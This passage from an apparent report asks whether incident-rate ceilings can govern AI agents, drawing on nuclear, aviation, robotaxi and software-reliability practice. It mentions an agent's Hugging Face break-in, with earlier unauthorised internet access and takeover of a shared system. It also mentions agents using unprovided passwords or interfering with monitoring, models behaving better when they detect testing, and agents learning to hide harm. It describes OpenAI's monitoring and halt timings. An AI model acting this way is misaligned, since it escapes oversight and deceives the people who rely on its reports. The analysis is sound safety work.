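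At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded the emergency generators and three reactor cores melted. Counting only those three meltdowns and the accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, the world's power reactors have had five severe core accidents in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. If Fukushima counts as one event, the rate is about one per 6,700. Both rates are worse than the American benchmark, but they combine reactors with very different designs and regulators, and there have been too few accidents to determine the true rate.

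Fukushima also exposed a gap in the 1986 policy, which limits deaths but sets no goal for land contamination. NRC staff had pointed out in 1997 that Chernobyl showed how severe such contamination could be. After Fukushima, the commission chose to update its guidance on economic costs instead of adding a goal.

### Tolerable risk in Britain

The British approach also came out of nuclear power. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the proposed Sizewell B reactor recommended that the HSE publish guidelines on "tolerable" risk. The HSE's response covered nuclear power stations, and the agency later extended the idea to other industries.

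HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. An activity is unacceptable in all but exceptional cases if its annual risk of death is above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. An annual risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. A risk between these levels is tolerable only if the organisation has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

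Under ALARP, an organisation must adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a measure would halve the annual risk of death for each of 200 workers, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. Over 20 years it would prevent 0.2 deaths on average (200 × 0.00005 × 20). At the HSE's 2001 benchmark of £1 million per death prevented, that benefit is worth £200,000. If the measure cost £300,000, it would fail a simple comparison of costs and benefits, but ALARP would probably still require it. If it cost £5 million, the organisation could probably refuse.

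ALARP is stricter than a fixed limit in that a company already well below the limit still has to make cheap improvements. The disadvantage is that companies can't always predict which costs an inspector or a court will consider grossly disproportionate.

The HSE admits that its upper limits "rarely bite". Even in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), the death rate in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 13,000, far below the limit for workers. Public concern often matters more. From 1994 to 1999, domestic gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain, which is below the level that the HSE calls broadly acceptable. The HSE still took firm action, partly because some of the people at risk were tenants whose landlords had skipped simple safety checks.

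A separate limit covers accidents that kill many people at once. The HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. It based this limit on a single case, the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

### Self-driving cars and the human baseline

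Developers of self-driving cars can use human drivers as an existing baseline for comparison. Crash rates are a better basis for this comparison than the disengagement reports that California has abandoned, because crash rates measure harm.

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, published a comparison of crash rates for Waymo's robotaxis and human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over roughly 50 million miles of autonomous driving. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be chance.

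Waymo's advantage varied widely by city. Its crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception to the overall result. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data are much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers.

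Waymo's own figures from September are more favourable and cover more driving. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that, by Waymo's count, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. That implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026. Waymo puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

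It is still too early to compare deaths. American drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which works out to only about three over the same distance.

Philip Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, raises several problems with comparing robotaxis to the average human driver. New robotaxis have safety features that many older cars lack, and the human average includes drunk drivers and bad weather. A software update can also introduce a fault that miles driven before the update would not have revealed.

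Koopman's main objection would apply even if the comparison were perfect. He imagines that self-driving cars replace all others and cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every one of the 10,000 is a child on a school crossing, hit by a car speeding through a red light. Few would accept that result, even though total deaths would fall. He stresses that he doesn't expect this to happen, and uses it to show that people also care about who gets hurt and whether someone could have prevented it.

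He therefore wants a vehicle to meet several requirements at once. It should be no worse than human drivers on average, put no identifiable group at substantially greater risk, obey traffic laws unless it has a good reason not to, and avoid the crashes that a competent driver would avoid. A very good average would not make up for failing another requirement.

The case for checking safety separately for each group is strong, but it requires much more data. A company with 185 injury crashes can estimate its overall rate fairly well, but perhaps only a handful of those crashes involved children. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If a vehicle is exactly as safe as a human driver for each of 20 groups, and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly finding it worse, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will appear to be at greater risk (1 − 0.95²⁰).

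### Error budgets in software operations

Companies that run online services also set numerical reliability targets, called service-level objectives, and compare them with actual performance. For example, a target might be that 99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days, which leaves an error budget of 0.1%. Google's engineers popularised the idea as a way to settle arguments between developers, who want to release changes quickly, and operations staff, who want the service to stay up.

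Suppose an online shop receives 10 million requests in 30 days and has an objective of 99.9%:

| | Failed requests |
|---|---|
| Budget for the 30 days (0.1% of 10 million) | 10,000 |
| Routine errors, at 0.03% of requests | 3,000 |
| A faulty release that makes 10% of requests fail for four hours | 5,556 |
| Left | 1,444 |

The shop receives about 231 requests a minute, so a complete outage of just over six minutes would use up what remains. Under a typical policy, the team would then stop releasing new features and work only on reliability until the service met its objective again.

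With an error budget, everyone agrees beforehand on what happens when it is used up, which is mostly not true of the aviation and nuclear figures. An error budget also discourages excessive caution, since a team that never uses its budget could probably release changes faster. But it works because a failed request usually does little harm and the customer can try again. Every failure counts equally, so the loss of one customer's entire order history would count as one failed request out of 10,000.

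### Investigation, reporting and the authority to stop

Commercial aviation's record is far better than the accident rate the British regulators started from. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts the fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. Calculations about system failures alone can't explain that record, because they leave out pilots, weather and air traffic control.

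This is partly because the industry learns from its accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes independently of the FAA, so it can criticise the FAA's own decisions. Under international rules, the purpose of these investigations is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. They can show that an assumption behind a calculation was wrong, as happened with the 737 MAX.

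Near misses are harder to learn from because the people involved may be the only ones who know about them. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

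The US set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The FAA also waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. This gives people a reason to admit mistakes that would otherwise stay hidden. The system receives around 100,000 reports a year.

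These reports help identify hazards, but they can't provide an incident rate because reporting is voluntary. Rates have to come from other records, such as flight data.

Finally, someone has to be able to act on a warning before any figure changes. On an American aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor can halt landings after seeing something wrong on the deck. Permission to stop isn't always enough, because people also have to recognise the danger. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig were allowed to stop any job they considered unsafe. On 20 April 2010 the crew misread a pressure test and carried on, and the explosion that evening killed 11 people.

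### High-reliability organisations and normal accidents

Researchers have long disagreed about whether good management can make the most dangerous technologies safe. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. These organisations did complicated, dangerous work at high speed with very few serious accidents. The group called them high-reliability organisations and, along with later researchers, tried to identify what they had in common.

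They found that staff treated small errors as signs of larger problems, trained constantly, and kept extra people and equipment for emergencies. In a crisis, whoever knew most made the decisions, regardless of rank. In one well-known case, a sailor reported losing a tool on a carrier's deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land while the crew searched the deck. The next day, the commander praised the sailor in front of the crew.

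The best argument for this school is that organisations such as aircraft carriers have so few disasters. Carriers land aircraft on a short moving deck, at night, with crews whose average age is about 20 and who leave after a few years. If complexity made disasters inevitable, carriers should have far more of them. On this view, a low accident rate comes from habits that an organisation has to keep up every day, and setting a target won't produce it.

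After studying the Three Mile Island accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are so tightly connected that a problem spreads before people can understand it.

At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out, suggesting that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators, misled by their instruments, believed there was too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Each of these faults was minor, and the operators' response made sense given what they could see.

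Perrow's argument is strongest against the usual remedies. Backups and alarms add parts that can interact in new ways. Handling unforeseen interactions requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, but tightly connected systems need strict central procedures, and an organisation can't fully have both. If he is right, the calculated risk is least trustworthy in the most complex systems, because the calculation includes only the interactions that someone thought of.

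The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found a long series of close calls in the records, although the absence of any accidental nuclear war had seemed to favour the high-reliability school. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, that was climbing a fence, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm and sent pilots to nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them from taking off.

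The case supports Perrow, since a safety device created the danger, but an alert officer also prevented the worst outcome. Defenders of the high-reliability school can add that the US nuclear industry has had no core meltdown since Three Mile Island, despite thousands of reactor-years. They credit better training and the sharing of information about mistakes. Such a record can't easily refute Perrow's theory, because the theory doesn't specify how often normal accidents should happen. Critics of the high-reliability school can reply that researchers chose the model organisations because they had been successful, and that few companies have a navy's budget or its freedom to put safety ahead of profit.

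## Whether incident-rate targets can work for AI agents

An incident-rate target is a ceiling on the incident rate that a company sets in advance, along with what it will do if its agents exceed it. The case for setting one depends on five claims:

- Companies can count the harm their agents do.
- An agent's past incident rate is a good guide to its future rate.
- Agents do enough work to show whether they meet the target.
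- A target makes people work more safely and doesn't just make them report less.
- The rate of small incidents is informative about the risk of catastrophic ones.

All five hold fairly well for frequent, minor incidents and much less well for rare, severe ones.

### Counting the harm

A company can't hold its agents to a limit on incidents if it doesn't notice them. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents at once (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It also began introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues internally. A new reporting process can make a company's recorded incident rate jump even if its agents are behaving no worse than before.

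Some harm also comes from a series of steps that are each acceptable, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. A target should therefore count outcomes, such as a lost database, and use the number of actions only to measure exposure.

An incomplete count can still support a target if monitoring always catches the same share of incidents. If it always finds half, the trend will be right and the company can halve its ceiling to compensate. But monitoring changes, and the recorded trend can then be wrong. Suppose real incidents fall from 40 to 32 while the monitor's catch rate improves from 50% to 75%. The recorded number rises from 20 to 24, and the company may exceed its ceiling even though it reduced incidents and improved its monitoring. To correct for this, it would have to keep measuring the catch rate with planted cases.

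Counting incidents works best for damage that someone soon notices, such as a wrong payment or a deleted table. It works badly for data theft and quiet intrusions, because the victim may never discover them.

### Whether past rates carry over to new models

Even a perfect count of incidents covers only past models and tasks. Companies often replace their models, and customers tend to give better models harder tasks.

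*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how steadily agents behave. The researchers drew on ideas from aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing to develop twelve metrics, which they applied to 15 models. They used two sets of tasks, one for general assistants and one that simulates customer service. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, introduced faults into the agents' tools and asked the agents how confident they were.

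| Group | What the metrics cover | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions and similar costs | Low. Agents choose similar actions each time but vary the order |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with faulty tools, a changed environment and reworded instructions | Good with faults, much worse with rewording |
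| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines the two | Confidence matches success rates better than it did, but often fails to separate successes from failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | Fewer violations in recent models, but wrong charges and refunds persist |

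Consistency of outcomes matters most for a target. For each task, the researchers calculate (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, and average the results over all tasks. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does one that fails every time, because both are perfectly consistent. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. *New Paper*, a February 2026 post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on an earlier version with 14 models, reports scores ranging from 30% to 75%.

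Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases covered by Princeton University's study, while overall reliability improved only slightly. The study's summary, *Key Findings*, reports that reliability improved moderately on highly structured tasks and barely at all on open-ended ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. A company that switches to a more capable model could therefore see more tasks succeed on average but get less predictable behaviour on any one of them.

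These results date from the first half of 2026, so they don't cover models released since then. They also measure success and rule-breaking in test environments, and an agent can fail a task without harming anyone.

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, so the incident rate measured before release may be too low. A record of real work is more trustworthy, but it can still mislead if the model would misbehave only in a situation that hasn't arisen yet.

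Old records still have some value. A company could run the new model alongside the old one on the same tasks, compare their near misses, and count part of the old model's record towards the new one's. For instance, it might count 1.2 billion clean actions by the old model as 300 million by the new one. However, the company would have to use its judgement to choose a quarter rather than a half or a tenth, because the data can't determine the right fraction.

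### The burden of proof

If a company's agents take 50 million actions a month and it will tolerate at most one severe incident a year, its target is at most one incident per 600 million actions, or about 1.7 per billion. By the rule of three, the company would need about 1.8 billion actions without a severe incident, or 36 months of operation, to show with 95% confidence that its agents meet the target.

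The time needed depends heavily on the ceiling:

| Ceiling | Incidents allowed per year | Clean record needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per million actions | 600 | 3 million actions | 2 days |
| 1 per 10 million | 60 | 30 million | 18 days |
| 1 per 600 million | 1 | 1.8 billion | 3 years |
| 1 per 60 billion | 0.01 | 180 billion | 300 years |

Even agents that meet the target may fail this test. If their true rate is exactly one severe incident a year, they have a 5% chance of going 36 months without one. If their true rate is a tenth of that, they still have about a 26% chance of at least one incident in that period. After one incident, the company would need about 57 months in total, without a second, to reach the same confidence.

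It is also hard to show that agents have exceeded the ceiling. If the true rate is one severe incident a year, chance alone will produce three or more in about 8% of years, so the company would need four in a year to be 95% confident that the rate was too high. Agents with three times the permitted rate would cause four or more in only about 35% of years, so an annual check would usually miss the excess.

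When agents take more actions, a company can demonstrate a given incident rate sooner, but more incidents occur at that rate. If the company's agents take ten times as many actions at the same incident rate, it can collect 1.8 billion actions in less than four months, but it should expect ten severe incidents a year. Anthropic's automated check covered more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. At that volume, demonstrating a rate of 1.7 severe incidents per billion would take less than two months, but that rate would allow about 20 severe incidents a year.

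Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar result for ordinary software in 1993. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* concludes that statistical methods can't establish the failure rates that life-critical software needs, because the testing would take far too long. Butler and Finelli also found that two possible shortcuts don't solve the problem. The first, reliability growth modeling, extrapolates from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but it also requires an impractical amount of testing. The second is to run several separately written programs and rely on them not to fail together. Multiplying their failure rates gives the combined rate only if they fail independently, and no experiment can confirm that at such low rates.

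The same problem arises when a company relies on both an automated reviewer and a monitor, since the two may miss the same harmful actions.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much confidence a clean record justifies. The demand for failure probabilities below one in a billion per hour in some safety-critical systems had prompted their work, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. If someone starts with no strong opinion about the failure rate and then sees a system run for a time *t* without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time *s* without failing is roughly

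*t* ÷ (*t* + *s*)

After 36 months without a severe incident, the company's agents would have a 75% chance of getting through the next year without one (36 ÷ 48), but only a 50% chance of getting through another 36 months. Anyone who wants to be more confident needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that people can claim on scientific grounds "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

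Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the argument to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

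Waymo's cars have now driven 271 million miles, so the distance is now achievable. But Waymo changed its software along the way, so the early miles are weaker evidence about the current version. AI agents accumulate experience much faster than cars, which helps, but companies also replace the models faster.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents acting alone in high-stakes settings need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering. In February, they didn't think agents based on language models were on track to reach that level, though they acknowledge that they could be wrong. If the trend they measured continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in three years. They expect slower progress because they think each tenfold cut in failures will be about as hard as the previous one.

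High accuracy alone wouldn't meet the target of one severe incident a year. If a typical task takes 50 actions, the company's agents attempt 12 million tasks a year. They would fail 12,000 of those at 99.9% accuracy and 120 at 99.999%. Even at 99.999%, the company would meet the target only if no more than one of the 120 failures were severe. It therefore also needs to limit how much damage a failed task can do, which is often easier than preventing the failure.

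### What a target does to reporting

BP's oil refinery in Texas City had an unusually low injury rate in 2004, by the measure that American companies report to the government. Injury rates also counted towards staff bonuses. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting part of the refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. Some escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

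The US Chemical Safety Board investigated and found eight earlier serious releases of flammable material from the same stack. The liquid had also risen too high during most earlier restarts of the tower. Managers hadn't investigated these events. The injury rate didn't reflect them because nobody had been hurt, and it mostly measured accidents such as falls and cuts. The investigators also found that managers didn't encourage staff to report safety problems, and that some staff feared retaliation for doing so.

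BP's managers mistook the injury rate at Texas City, which may have been accurate, for evidence that the risk of an explosion was under control. A company that set a limit on minor incidents involving its AI agents could make the same mistake.

A target also gives people a reason to report less. If a team will lose permissions after one more incident, it may be tempted to classify the next one as a near miss. Similarly, if a company trains agents by rewarding them for a low number of recorded incidents, it may teach them to hide harm as well as to avoid it.

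Incidents should be harder to conceal with agents than at a refinery, because the harness records the agents' actions automatically and an outsider can check the records later. A company can also follow aviation in protecting anyone who reports an incident promptly, while treating an incident that an auditor finds first as a more serious breach. Severity ratings are harder to protect from pressure, because someone has to judge whether an exposed file was sensitive or how serious the loss of a day's work was. That person shouldn't belong to the team whose permissions depend on the rating.

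None of this proves that an incident-rate target improves conduct, and nobody has tested one on AI agents. A target probably helps when the team can see which changes would lower the rate, such as removing a dangerous permission, but it probably does little when incidents are so rare that the team goes years without one regardless of what the team does.

### Whether small incidents predict large ones

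Companies could manage rare catastrophes much more easily if they could estimate their risk by counting common mishaps. The best-known argument that they can comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. People usually draw the ratio as a triangle, with the major injury at the top. Many safety managers concluded that reducing the accidents at the bottom would reduce deaths in proportion.

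Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele object that Heinrich's original records no longer exist, so nobody can check the ratio. They also point out that serious injuries often have different causes from minor ones. Supporters have some evidence too. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018) examined records from over 25,000 US mining sites and found that minor injuries at a site helped predict later deaths there.

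The two sides are easier to reconcile if one asks whether small and large accidents share a cause. The Texas City explosion was closely related to earlier overfilled towers and vapour releases but had little to do with falls and cuts, so halving the number of falls would not have made the tower any less dangerous.

An agent that edits the wrong file and one that breaks into another company's servers are probably failing in different ways, so a fall in wrong edits is weak evidence that break-ins have become less likely. Before the Hugging Face break-in, agents had already reached the internet without permission and gained control of a shared system. These warnings were much closer to the break-in than wrong edits are. A company worried about catastrophes should count such warnings separately, along with attempts to use passwords that nobody gave the agent or to interfere with monitoring.

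A count of precursors can still leave out the real danger, because people choose the categories in advance. Bodkin and colleagues quote one of 25 AI researchers surveyed in 2026 about limits on automated AI research. The researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the risk behind it. Precursor counts help detect known routes to a catastrophe, but a new route may still exist even if the counts fall to zero.

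### What AI companies have set instead

No AI company in the available evidence has published a ceiling on its agents' incident rate. AI companies' published commitments are mostly about detecting and stopping harmful behaviour. The several commitments OpenAI has made since the Hugging Face break-in concern how much it monitors, how fast it can stop an agent and what it must document.

OpenAI has expanded its monitoring commitment in stages. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) required monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, a more capable model, it required monitoring of every use with tools. By 18 November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards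 after security incident* (2026).

Detectors that need little computing first examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing to examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI says the monitoring uses computing equal to roughly 20% of what it takes to run the monitored models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI didn't say what share of its total computing it monitors.

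OpenAI has also set time limits. In August it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detected worrying activity. If the monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm and are "expected" to pause the activity if they can't. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the pause as an immediate halt, which is stronger than OpenAI's wording.

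An alert doesn't stop a model by itself. Olivier (2026) reports in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* that one reason OpenAI revised its procedures was that an alert didn't lead to the expected stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the new system, which connects all the research computing in which models produce output and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed the system to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it goes down itself.

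Most of the delay comes before that decision. If the alert and the review each take their full 30 minutes, an agent that takes ten actions a minute could take 600 before anyone decides to stop it, and about six more in the 35 seconds that follow. Working together, 700 such agents could take 420,000 actions before the decision and about 4,000 after it. OpenAI would therefore gain much more from halving the time people take to decide than from halving the 35 seconds.

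A company can test these limits whenever it likes, which is a practical advantage over an incident rate. If it runs 100 drills and the system stops the model in time in every one, the failure rate is probably below 3%. But a fast halt limits only harm that takes time to build up, and a model can delete a database or send a confidential file in a second.

OpenAI also wants to write safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand criticism, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case might claim that an agent can't damage customers' data, then support the claim with the design of the sandbox, the results of attempts to break out of it, and the agent's record so far. An incident rate can be part of the evidence, so the argument doesn't have to depend entirely on a figure that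 can take years to establish.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration because AI models gain unexpected complexity with each new level of capability and are harder to argue about rigorously than aircraft or reactors. This difficulty is a weakness of safety cases, since a long document can persuade readers without being right. A numerical ceiling at least gives outsiders something definite to check.

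### Designs that could work

A company could set a different maximum incident rate for each level of severity, as aviation does. It could base the levels on Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, which recommends stronger controls where the stakes are high, where an action is irreversible (such as a payment, a deletion or a sent message), and where the agent has more freedom to choose its tools or keep a memory between sessions.

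For agents that take 50 million actions a month, the ceilings might look like this:

| Severity | Example | Ceiling | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A wrong edit that someone undoes within an hour | 1 per 100,000 actions, or 500 a month | Tracks the monthly rate |
| Moderate | A private email to the wrong customer | 1 per 10 million actions, or 5 a month | Acts if there are ten or more in a month |
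| Severe | The permanent loss of a customer's database | 1 a year | Investigates every case |
| Catastrophic | Lasting damage to a power grid | No numerical rate | Requires several safeguards, so that no single failure can cause it |

The monthly figures are large enough to reveal a rise in incidents. If moderate incidents average five a month, chance will produce ten or more in only about 3% of months. If the average doubles to ten, just over half of months will have ten or more, so the company will probably notice the change within two or three months. For minor incidents, even a rise from 500 to 550 a month would be hard to explain by chance, as long as the incidents are independent.

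Keeping the severity levels separate also prevents many harmless tasks from hiding a few terrible ones. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtracting the result from 1. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1, so an agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent with high-severity violations in 1% of tasks. Because averaging can hide serious violations, they leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as a separate problem.

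With an error budget, the company would automatically restrict its agents once they exceeded a set number of incidents in a month. The budget has to be larger than the average it is meant to enforce. If the agents averaged five moderate incidents a month and the budget were also five, they would exceed it in 38% of months by chance alone. A budget of nine would reduce that to about 3%.

The restriction also has to work. If the company responds by sending its staff more permission prompts, and they catch 14% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, ten incidents would fall only to between eight and nine. Removing the agents' access to live databases would prevent every incident that depends on it. The budget should therefore require limits on what agents can do, and add human review only where people have the time and knowledge to do it properly.

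Severe incidents don't belong in an error budget, because a company shouldn't treat the permanent loss of a customer's data as an allowable failure.

Companies could also give agents more freedom only as they build up a good record. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies require agents to reach reliability thresholds before moving from a sandbox to live systems, much as aircraft need certification before they enter service. OpenAI took a similar approach to training in August, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

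For example, a company might let an agent prepare payments that a person has to approve. After 30,000 payments without a harmful proposal, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 would be harmful, and let the agent make small payments alone. It has to count every harmful proposal, including those the reviewers stopped. If the agent proposed ten harmful payments and people caught eight, the incident log would contain only two, and the harm would increase fivefold without the reviewers.

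This design handles new models best, because each one can start with fewer permissions and earn the rest. But it is slow, and a company whose competitors skip the waiting period will be under pressure to shorten it. The record also covers only the kind of work the agent has done, so thirty thousand routine payments to known suppliers are little evidence of how it would handle a fraudulent invoice.

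All of these designs could still allow total harm to grow as agents do more work. A limit on the total would prevent this. If the company in the earlier example were limited to one severe incident a year, a tenfold increase in its agents' activity would require the rate to fall from one per 600 million actions to one per 6 billion.

The company would then need 18 billion clean actions to show it was within the limit, which again takes 36 months. Extra activity no longer speeds up the proof, because the limit becomes stricter at the same pace. A limit on total harm therefore works better as a trigger for a response than as something a company can prove it meets. After one severe incident, for instance, the company might stop expanding its use of agents until it had found and fixed the cause.

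A company's own limit doesn't control the total across an industry, either. If 50 companies each allow themselves one severe incident a year, the public could face 50 a year. A regulator could set an overall limit and divide it among them, but it would have to decide whether a company that runs ten times as many agents should get ten times the allowance. It would also have to revise the shares whenever a new company started using agents.
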